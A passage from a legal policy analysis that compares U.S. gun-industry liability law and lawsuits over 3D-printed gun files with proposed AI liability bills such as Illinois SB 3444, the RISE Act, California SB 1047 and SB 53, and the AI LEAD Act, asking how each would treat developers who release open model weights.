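In 2021 New York passed a law written to fit the predicate exception. The law prohibits gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to a danger to the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct, and requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products from being sold or used illegally. Officials and injured people can sue under it.

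The industry challenged the law before anyone had used it against a company. The Second Circuit upheld it in July 2025 because it expressly regulates guns, whereas the general nuisance law behind New York City's suit did not. The challengers also had to show that the law could never be applied validly, which is difficult. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law an attempt to "end-run" the 2005 Act. He noted that the law covers reckless conduct, while the Act's exception requires a knowing violation. He expected companies to defeat many individual suits on such grounds.

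The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on June 15, 2026, according to its docket for *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* (2026). Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* interprets this as a sign that states still have room to legislate. But refusing to hear a case does not endorse the ruling, and the industry can still challenge particular uses of the law.

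California's version, the Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, has fared worse in court. It requires reasonable controls, prohibits "abnormally dangerous" gun products and bans certain unfair business practices. In February 2024 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's Attorney General from enforcing the ban on abnormally dangerous products against members of the industry's trade association. He dismissed the association's challenges to the other two rules because it had not shown that its members were likely to break them. The order, *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Bonta* (on FindLaw), gives the example of a Tennessee manufacturer that ships rifles to a shop in Arizona. A thief steals them from a customer and commits a crime in California. Under the ban, both the manufacturer and the shop could be liable in California although neither did business there. The judge thought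 this probably violated constitutional limits on a state's power over commerce elsewhere.

If a state passed a special liability law for AI, a laboratory that published weights in another state could raise the same objection. The objection is weaker against ordinary negligence claims, since courts have long let people sue out-of-state companies over in-state injuries.

In June 2026 a U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), proposed to close the route New York had used. A state statute would support a suit only if it imposed specific and concrete obligations on the industry, and suits based on nuisance or negligence would not qualify. The draft would also bar suits by foreign governments and drop the requirement that manufacturers hold a licence. It would extend the immunity, which already covers misuse, to the unlawful "alteration, or modification"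 of a gun. If a law for AI developers used the same words, it would protect them when someone stripped the safeguards from a model they had released.

### Two proposed shields for AI

Both main AI proposals are more limited than the gun law. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would protect developers from liability for certain catastrophes. The RISE Act, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), deals with mistakes in professional work.

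| | 2005 gun law | Illinois SB 3444 | Federal RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers; ammunition sellers; trade associations | Anyone who has trained a frontier model | Anyone who builds or modifies an AI product, or distributes one under their own name |
| Harm covered | Harm from criminal or unlawful misuse | "Critical harm" | Errors made while a licensed professional uses the product for a client |
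| Main conditions | A federal licence, except for ammunition sellers | A published safety protocol, which the developer followed before release, and a report on test results | Published descriptions of the model, its instructions and its known limits |
| Conduct with no protection | Knowing violation of a gun statute, and the other exceptions | Intentionally or recklessly causing the harm | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud |

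Under SB 3444, critical harm means killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would therefore not apply if a person used a model as a tool to attack a hospital, but it might if an AI agent caused $1 billion of damage on its own. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make releasers strictly liable for many of the same disasters.

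Under this threshold, a developer whose carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people could be liable, but if the attack killed 100, the developer could be immune. The threat of damages can encourage prevention even if, as a supporter could argue, no company can pay for the largest disasters. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer spent $10 million on prevention to protect its own assets. Immunity would remove that incentive, as long as the developer met the bill's conditions and was not reckless.

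### Could a releaser of weights qualify?

An open-weight developer could qualify for protection under SB 3444 if training its model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or $100 million of computing. A laboratory that built a dangerous model below both thresholds would get no protection. The developer's safety protocol must explain how it protects weights that it has not released. The protocol must also explain how the developer will monitor for harm, but only "to the extent" that it deploys the model itself, so an open-weight developer would not have to promise monitoring that it could not carry out.

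The conditions are also easy to meet. A developer must have a protocol that describes its tests, risk thresholds and precautions, but the bill does not require it to test the model with its refusals removed, or to withhold a model that fails. A developer with such a protocol can satisfy the remaining conditions by agreeing either to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency does not have to find the models safe.

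The bill doesn't define "release," so a developer could publish its protocol and test report when it launches a closed service, publish the weights a year later, and argue that it has already met the conditions. A court might reject this argument because open release changes the risk even if the model stays the same, but the text doesn't rule it out. Someone who then fine-tuned the model would probably not count as its developer and would remain liable. A person harmed by the modified model could be left with a claim only against an anonymous modifier, not the company.

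The RISE Act is easier for releasers to use. Suppose a doctor relies on an open-weight model that gives a wrong dose, and a patient is injured. The releaser would be immune if it had published a model card describing the training data, tests and limits, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and clear guidance for professionals. It would lose immunity for later harm caused by its failure to update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new fault. A releaser can update the documents even though it cannot recall the model. A company that modified the model would need to publish documents for its own version.

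The patient could still sue the doctor, who is licensed and often insured. The RISE Act would therefore harm victims much less than SB 3444, under which there may be nobody else able to pay. The Act would also do little to encourage switching for frontier capabilities, because it covers errors made in serving a professional's client, and a cyberattack is not such an error.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. SB 3444 missed a series of committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). Illinois instead passed SB 315 with broad support, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that it requires large AI companies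 to develop plans for reducing risks and undergo independent audits every year. SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for writing such plans. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill-tracking page, still listed the federal bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, a year after its introduction.

### What a shield does to the decision to publish

A shield's effect on switching depends on who gets it and what they must do to qualify. The table applies different shields to the earlier example of a $10 billion attack and a $20 million precaution, with the same chances of an attack and of being held liable. It assumes that the shield covers the attack and that skipping the precaution is not reckless. Each figure is the total cost of the developer's cheapest option, including precautions, paperwork and expected damages.

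| Shield | Cost of staying closed | Cost of publishing | Saving from publishing | Who takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | Closed developer |
| Closed developers only | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million | Nobody |
| Releasers only | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | Closed developer |
| Both, with no conditions | $0 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |
| Both, if they publish $1 million of paperwork | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | Nobody |
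| Both, if they take the precaution | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | Closed developer |

A liability shield for closed developers removes their motive to switch to open release, and may discourage open release, but it also removes their reason to take the precaution. A shield only for developers who release their weights makes release even more attractive. Shielding both without conditions makes liability irrelevant to the choice between open and closed release, but leaves the risk of an attack at 1%.

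Requiring the precaution works for the closed developer but not for the releaser, which would rather accept $10 million of expected liability than spend $20 million to escape it. The shield would persuade the releaser only if courts held releasers liable more than one time in five. A conditional shield is therefore a weak incentive for anyone who already expects to avoid liability. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the drafting of the RISE Act, saw a similar weakness in that bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), he tentatively endorsed it but warned that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. He also thought 30 days was too long in a crisis and worried that companies would hide too much by calling it a trade secret.

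SB 3444 most closely matches the paperwork row, because developers write their own protocols. A protocol might still lead some of them to test more carefully, especially if a record of ignored warnings could later show recklessness. But a developer that wants immunity with the least effort could write a protocol that requires very little and follow it.

### Are guns a good model?

Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced the RISE Act, says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and gives developers predictable standards. Defenders of the gun law also value predictability. Jacobs warned that vague duties could destroy the gun industry through legal costs, damages, and difficulty getting insurance and capital. In the 2005 Act, Congress objected to letting a "maverick judicial officer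 or petit jury" expand liability when legislatures had not. An AI developer could reasonably ask for the same protection against having a jury decide, years later, which tests it should have run.

Fears of ruin can be exaggerated, though. Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James* notes that gun companies said New York's law would put them out of business, and reports no evidence five years later that it has. This is weak evidence of what heavy damages would do, because the companies spent much of that time fighting the law itself.

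A stronger reason not to copy the gun law is that Congress gave immunity to an industry that already had to obtain licences, keep sales records and, for dealers, check buyers' backgrounds. Jackson described the Act as leaving the industry's duties to legislatures, and the predicate exception lets victims sue when a company knowingly breaks those duties. If a legislature protects AI developers before imposing comparable duties on them, victims will have few violations to sue over. SB 3444 has no equivalent of the predicate exception, so a developer could knowingly break another AI safety law and remain immune, unless the violation amounted to recklessness or meant that the developer had failed the bill's own conditions.

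## Files for 3D-printed guns

The 2005 Act gives little help to people who publish files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a gun. Like someone who releases model weights, they give away a file and cannot get the copies back. American states first threatened these publishers under negligence law and later banned distribution of the files. The publishers argue that their code is speech, and people who release model weights could argue the same.

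### Takedowns and copies

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by the activist Cody Wilson, published files for making a plastic pistol almost entirely with a 3D printer. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the organisation to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them online broke the rules on exporting weapons data. Defense Distributed complied, but users had already copied the files to other sites, including The Pirate Bay.

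Defense Distributed sued the department in 2015 and failed to get an early court order letting it publish. In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to permit publication and pay nearly $40,000 of the organisation's legal costs. Defense Distributed put the files back online in late July. Several states immediately went to a federal judge in Seattle, who suspended the government's permission on July 31. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its publications in 2012–13 and 2018 led to millions of downloads.

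New Jersey also acted on its own. In July 2018 its Attorney General sent Defense Distributed a letter threatening legal action unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents by August 1. He argued that publication violated New Jersey's public nuisance and negligence laws. Defense Distributed removed the files by July 31. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, appeals judge Krause (2026) describes the removal as compliance with the letter. But the Seattle order came the same day, so the threat of a tort suit may not have been the only reason.

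Defense Distributed then took orders on its website and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for printing a gun, by any means, to an unlicensed person in the state. Delaware passed a similar law in 2021, and California has banned distribution to most people since 2023. Defense Distributed resumed publishing the files online in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses to send files to people abroad or to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

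The law therefore changed the behaviour of a company with an address and a well-known leader. Meanwhile, Deterrence Dispensed, an unincorporated association that began in 2019, had also started publishing files. It became the Gatalog Foundation in 2021. California alleges that anyone could download its files without any check. Users whom Defense Distributed turned away could go there instead, which would be displacement, but nobody seems to have measured how many did.

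### The Third Circuit's ruling

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, sued New Jersey's Attorney General within days of the 2018 letter. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the dismissal of the case on February 12, 2026. Courthouse News' *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* reported that the state could continue to enforce its limits.

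Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent." A court must test a restriction on covered code under free-speech rules, but the restriction may still pass.

The plaintiffs relied on *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let a professor challenge limits on posting encryption code. That court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because performing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without anyone expressing an idea. Krause also reasoned that an act does not gain free-speech protection just because it could teach somebody something, citing law professor Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a free-speech right to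 rob a bank in order to show someone how it is done.

Krause told courts to decide coverage case by case, looking at five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code, which people can read, or object code, which is meant for computers;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what it is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The plaintiffs lost because they had given the court too little information to apply these factors. In their complaint, they listed file formats and claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract." They did not explain what the files contained, how people used them, or which ones New Jersey had banned. The law covers only files that someone could use to program a printer to make a gun or gun part, so a history of the pistol, for example, would be legal.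 The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add the missing details, but they refused.

The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing a gun are speech. A better-prepared publisher could still persuade the same court that they are.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) alleged "a number of analytical errors" in the opinion. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, and on August 10 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear it (No. 26-184). New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed one on November 25. As of December 2, the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on the petition.

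Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights site, that a single justice can request a response. The request therefore shows some interest but does not mean the Court will hear the case.

The petition raises two questions. The first is where the case belonged. The Fifth Circuit had held that a Texas judge was wrong to send it to New Jersey, and the New Jersey court then refused to send it back. The second is when a court should consider what code does. Defense Distributed argues that under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech, then considers its function when deciding whether the government may restrict it. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must show that the code is expressive before the state has to justify its law.

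This difference may matter less than it seems. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech when programmers shared it with one another, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

The case may also be poorly suited to settling the question. Even if the justices preferred the Sixth Circuit's rule, the complaint would still not identify which files New Jersey had banned. Defense Distributed replies that its allegations would have been enough under *Junger* and that the other issues can wait until the case returns to a lower court.

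### California's suit against Gatalog

On February 6, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPew LLC and three men, Alexander Holladay, Matthew Larosiere and John Elik, in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.* They allege that CTRLPew's website links to Gatalog's files and that the three men help run the businesses.

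The suit relies on three statutes. The first lets officials sue anyone who knowingly distributes gun-printing code to people in California, apart from licensed manufacturers and a few others such as police agencies. The second, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" causes, promotes or facilitates the unlawful manufacture of guns. The third prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

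Recklessness is much easier to prove than the intent Mexico had to show in its suit against Smith & Wesson. If a state passed a similar law on facilitating cyberattacks, a developer that released a model and ignored alarming results in its own tests could be liable even if it hoped nobody would misuse the model.

The state claims to have evidence of intent against Gatalog. CTRLPew sold merchandise urging people to "Laugh on the grave of gun control," and one design was aimed specifically at Californians. Its instructions called it legal in California, but the state says that printing it without a manufacturer's licence is a crime. The defendants also controlled what they published, because Gatalog's leaders had to approve each design before release. Two of the men ran a company that sold parts for completing the guns. One defendant published designs under an alias, but the state still identified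 him.

State investigators also tested whether the files worked. An analyst using a computer in California downloaded all the available files in June 2024, new files in March 2025 and the whole collection again in January 2026. In about one business day, the investigators printed the main part of one design and a firearms agent combined it with parts bought separately to make a working handgun.

This test is useful evidence because it shows what the code does, which the Third Circuit treats as a central question. The nearest equivalent for an open-weight model would be to remove the model's refusals and attempt a trial attack with its help. That would be less conclusive, because an investigator who succeeded might have supplied much of the skill.

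The state wants a court order to stop the distribution. It also asks for $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of the first two statutes, $2,500 for each violation of the third, and any profits the defendants made. If a court counted each of the roughly 150 designs as one violation of the first statute, each defendant would owe about $3.75 million under that statute alone. If it counted every download by a Californian, the total could be far higher. None of the penalties would compensate people shot with printed guns.

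The defendants have tried to use the First Amendment against the suit. CTRLPew sued Chiu in federal court in Florida, where both companies are based. According to Defense Distributed's petition, on February 27, 2026, the judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" and denied temporary relief because CTRLPew had not supplied the facts needed to apply it. The judge did not decide whether the files are speech either. California's suit appears to still be pending.

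### Did enforcement make the files harder to get?

There is good evidence that enforcement changed what Defense Distributed did, but little evidence that it reduced the supply of files. California had already banned distribution when its analyst found more than 200 files on Gatalog's pages in June 2024, and the analyst found more than 240 in January 2026. Gatalog evidently kept distributing files despite the ban, which nobody was enforcing against it. A court order might do more, but people who have already downloaded the files could publish them elsewhere, as they did in 2013.

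The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026) reports that California police recovered three "ghost guns" (homemade guns without serial numbers) in 2013 and 10,877 in 2021. Recoveries then levelled off, averaging just over 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025, although the figures for the last two years also include devices that convert guns to automatic fire.

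That pattern is weak evidence about printed guns, because people traditionally made ghost guns from kits and unfinished parts. San Francisco police recovered only about 40 guns with printed components between 2022 and 2025, out of hundreds of ghost guns connected with crimes. If rules on kits reduced the number of kit guns while the number of printed guns rose, the total could stay flat.

California alleges in a complaint that printing became a more attractive way around gun laws after a federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, required sellers of many gun kits to add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. Displacement in AI would look much like this. But the state gives no figures for how many people switched, and it has an interest in making printed guns seem like a growing threat. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026) reported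 that a federal judge has since weakened the rule, blocking parts of it in August for Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation.

Even a few downloads can matter. California says the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 was based on a design that Gatalog's predecessor had released. A law that stopped 99 out of 100 casual users might reduce accidents and impulsive crimes, but it would not necessarily stop someone who had planned a killing for months, and the hospital's attacker is more like that person.

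### Are weights speech?

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

Under the Third Circuit's factors, the government could argue that weights are functional. Nobody can read them as text, so they resemble object code more than source code, and most people who download a model do so to run it. The releaser could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that it publishes them to share its results with other researchers. *Corley* treated even object code as speech when programmers exchanged it this way.

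The releaser's reply seems strong enough to win coverage in many cases. Krause excluded *purely* functional code, which does not describe a model that researchers study and write about. But the releaser would have to present evidence that researchers use its model this way, whereas Defense Distributed merely asserted that its files had scientific value. The model's ability to write essays would not be enough, because the essays are different from the file of numbers that produces them.

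Coverage would not give the releaser a right to publish anything. Courts would probably treat a law about dangerous abilities more leniently than a law about opinions. They would ask whether it served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing any weights would be difficult to defend on that test, much more so than a ban limited to models that could break into a defended hospital network.

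A licence requirement raises a further problem because the government would decide in advance who may publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required such systems to have short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A licensing law for weights could include both with little loss of safety, as long as the deadline left enough time to test the model.

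### A damages claim compared with a ban

If the hospital sues the releaser for negligence, the First Amendment can matter even when no law bans the release, because a court that awards damages is using the government's power. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court limited libel damages for this reason. Krause wrote that the First Amendment gives no "absolute protection against tort liability" to manufacturers whose products cause damage because of defective code, wording that leaves room for some protection.

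How much protection the releaser gets should depend on how the model caused the harm. Krause cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which people became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. The appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because the claim was about the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools and which courts had treated as products. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is more like a faulty chart than a book. If a model explains a poison to someone who then makes it, the model is closer to the book, and the releaser would have a better free-speech defence.

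That defence can fail if the defendant intended to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded this intent for the purposes of the case, and an appeals court let the suit continue. The slogans on CTRLPew's merchandise might support a similar claim. An ordinary developer that trains its open-weight model to refuse requests for help with attacks has given plaintiffs no comparable evidence of intent.

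A negligence suit is also narrower than a ban because the hospital has to prove that this releaser was careless with this model, so a company that tested properly can keep publishing. But the suit can discourage speech too. A small laboratory that might owe $10 billion could decide not to publish a model even if a jury would have found the release reasonable. The two can also be similar in practice. In the 2018 letter, New Jersey's Attorney General used negligence law to demand that a publisher remove its files, though no court had found it careless.

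The hospital's lawyers could reduce this problem by suing over the missing tests instead of the publication itself. A duty to test a model before release restricts speech about as much as a duty to inspect a printing press, at least if the tests are affordable. A claim that the company should never have published the model is much closer to a ban.

### Where guns and models differ

New Jersey could define the files it wanted to ban by what they make. A similar law against weights that someone "may use to attack a computer network" would cover almost every capable model, including the ones that hospitals' security staff use. Legislators would have to set a capability threshold and keep adjusting it as ordinary models improved. People may also find thousands of new uses for a model after its release, whereas the lawful uses of a gun file don't increase over time.

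California can act against the distribution of the files partly because printing a gun without a licence is already illegal there. Running a downloaded model is not illegal, so a law against helping people to do something unlawful would apply to whoever released the model only if a user later did something unlawful with it.

Frontier models cost far more to produce than gun designs, which gives AI regulators an advantage, at least before release. Suitable printers start at about $200, and hobbyists can design guns in their spare time. CTRLPew's website credits one of the defendants with more than 20 designs. If California closed Gatalog, other enthusiasts could produce new designs, but they could not afford to train a replacement for a frontier model. Stopping one laboratory from publishing could therefore keep a capability out of circulation until another laboratory matched it and chose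 to publish.

Printed guns give enforcers an opportunity that a copied model may not, because someone has to buy a printer and materials and make each gun separately. In *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company*, Sharp (2026) reported in October that San Diego County had sued Polymaker, which makes plastic for 3D printers, alleging that it deliberately marketed the material for illegal guns. The nearest AI equivalent would be a cloud company that rents out the computers needed to run a large model. The company would be far easier to find than the hospital's attacker, but it could reply that it rents the same machines to everyone and had no reason to suspect this customer.

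## California's SB 1047 and the federal AI LEAD Act

A legislature that makes developers responsible for the models they release has to decide whether they stay responsible after someone else modifies a model. California tried to settle this in Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

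### SB 1047 and the $10 million modifier

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers had to write and follow a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

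These duties extended to altered copies, which the bill called derivatives. The first version made the original developer responsible for them no matter how much someone else had spent on the changes. A June amendment limited this responsibility to copies altered with less than a quarter of the computing power used in the original training. In the final version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it.

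The $10 million threshold would rarely have shifted responsibility from a model's releaser to someone who modified it. Stripping a model's safeguards costs far less, and hardly any of the hobbyists who publish uncensored models could spend that much. The releaser would have remained responsible for nearly all of these hobbyists' copies.

A victim such as the hospital could not have sued under the bill, because the bill left enforcement to the state. For a violation that caused harm, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, half the price of the precaution in the earlier example of an attack on a payments network. The Attorney General could also seek damages. The bill also covered companies that hide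 behind poor subsidiaries. If affiliated companies had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and the structure would prevent recovery, a court had to ignore it and hold them all liable.

### The open-source objection

Critics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, predicted that the bill would discourage open release. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything strangers will do with its weights, so one that faced penalties for misuse would stop publishing them. Li also objected to the bill's shutdown duty, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. Critics also expected the bill to hurt universities and startups, which it did not regulate, because they depend on weights that companies like Meta give away.

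Wiener replied that the bill did not affect startups and that victims could already sue careless developers under tort law. In August he also weakened the bill's standard, requiring developers to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amended bill limited the shutdown duty to training and to copies that the developer controlled, so a downloaded copy would have kept working after a shutdown.

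The objection to SB 1047's duty of care is harder to dismiss than the one about shutdown. Suppose a model could break into a defended hospital network once someone removed its refusals. Since no known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning, its developer could comply only by removing that ability or keeping the weights private. The bill would have discouraged that release, as its supporters intended. It might also have discouraged harmless releases if lawyers could not tell which risks a court would call unreasonable. Because the governor vetoed the bill, its effect on harmless releases is unknown.

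Newsom's veto message did not resolve the dispute. He mainly objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, and so might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

### What SB 53 kept

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

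SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases, annual audits, shutdown duty and rule about derivatives. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a company that publishes honest documents and follows them doesn't violate the law merely because its model causes a disaster.

The law gives developers little reason to switch from selling access to publishing weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a company owes the same report either way. A company that publishes weights may have fewer incidents to report, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The framework may be most useful in a private lawsuit, where the hospital could compare what the developer promised in it with what the developer did.

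California has since added to SB 53 without restoring the shutdown duty. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed two more bills in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

### The AI LEAD Act and one altered model

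The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), or S. 2937, would give private victims much more recourse by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over them in federal court. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares an AI model to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

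The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for open-source models and no minimum size. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or someone else's, which covers a student as well as Meta. It also covers products that are given away, because it refers to a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution." A university that gave away weights for research would therefore lose the protection it probably has under ordinary product liability law. The Reason article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* objects that companies would have to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools." Hobbyists would have the least time and money to spare for this.

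In the earlier example, a small firm built a bookkeeping assistant on a stranger's altered copy of gpt-oss-120b, and the assistant deleted a client's accounts. If the client is a self-employed builder who loses $300,000 and sues OpenAI, her loss is purely financial. That often defeats a negligence claim, but the AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the builder could claim that OpenAI was careless in designing the model, which includes testing it and choosing its training data. She would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She could also claim strict liability by showing that the model was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner." The bill requires proof of an alternative design only for the first claim. A court might require it for both, but if it didn't,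 the builder could bring the second claim without describing a safeguard that fine-tuning could not remove.

OpenAI's defence to strict liability would be that someone else had changed the model. The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification." A substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose, function or design, and that was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated" when the product left the developer's control. The natural reading is that a developer loses the defence if it authorised the change or should have anticipated it. The table shows the result of that reading for four changes, assuming each alters the model's function.

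| Change | Did the licence authorise it? | Should the releaser have anticipated it? | Could the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gpt-oss-120b to stop asking for confirmation | Yes | Probably | No |
| Removing Llama 4's refusals | No | Yes | No |
| Giving an Apache-licensed model an ability nobody expected | Yes | No | No |
| Doing the same to a model whose licence prohibits it | No | No | Yes, if the change alone caused the harm |

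So probably no change qualifies under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0. OpenAI could argue that a copyright permission isn't approval of everything people do with the model, but it would still have trouble showing that it could not have anticipated such a common kind of change.

Meta could argue that a change qualifies if it was unauthorised, even if Meta expected it. A court would have reason to doubt that reading, because it would make a licence's list of banned changes very valuable to the releaser. On the natural reading, a ban helps the releaser only with changes it did not foresee, and listing a change in the ban is good evidence that the releaser foresaw it.

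The word "solely" narrows the exception further. A stranger removed the refusals from the model used in the hospital attack, but the model's hacking ability came from its original training, so the change was not the only cause. The exception best fits a case where someone modifies a harmless model by teaching it something new and dangerous. Even then, it would not block a claim that the releaser had been careless.

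Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies a model is liable as a developer, but a change that the licence authorised does not count as a substantial modification. OpenAI's permission could therefore help the modifier avoid liability but hurt OpenAI. The builder would answer that the bill includes fine-tuning in "design," so anyone who fine-tunes a model is a developer, even with permission.

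The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the model's release and the injury had happened years earlier. People injured by old models would benefit, but the threat of damages can't make a company take more care over weights it has already published.

### When the developer cannot be sued

Under the bill, a deployer may be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. If the bookkeeping model came from a laboratory that had since gone bankrupt, the builder could recover from the bookkeeping firm as though the firm had designed the model. If OpenAI were in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the firm from the case unless it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the model. The bill refers to "the developer" as if each model had only one,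 so it is unclear what should happen when OpenAI is in court but the modifier is missing.

This rule would give businesses a reason to avoid models whose developers cannot pay. Suppose a defect has a 1% chance each year of costing a firm's clients $300,000. The firm could seek reimbursement from the model's developer, but it would seldom collect if the developer has vanished. It could then expect to pay about $3,000 a year, so it would do better to pay up to that much more each year for a model from a solvent company. That would counteract displacement among firms with enough assets to cover such a claim. A firm worth only $50,000 could lose no more than that, so it would treat the same risk as costing $500 a year and might take the free model.

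The bill would also bar developers from using contracts or terms to waive people's rights or to limit liability unreasonably, and courts could not enforce such terms. The MIT licence excludes all damages, so its disclaimer would probably fail against claims under the bill. A developer that releases a model for free could argue that limiting its liability is reasonable, but the ban on waiving rights has no exception for reasonable waivers.

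The AI LEAD Act would bar a foreign developer from making a model available in the United States until it names an agent, permanently resident there, to receive lawsuits. Someone suing Moonshot AI over a Kimi model could then avoid months of delay in delivering the papers to China, but would still have to find assets to collect from.

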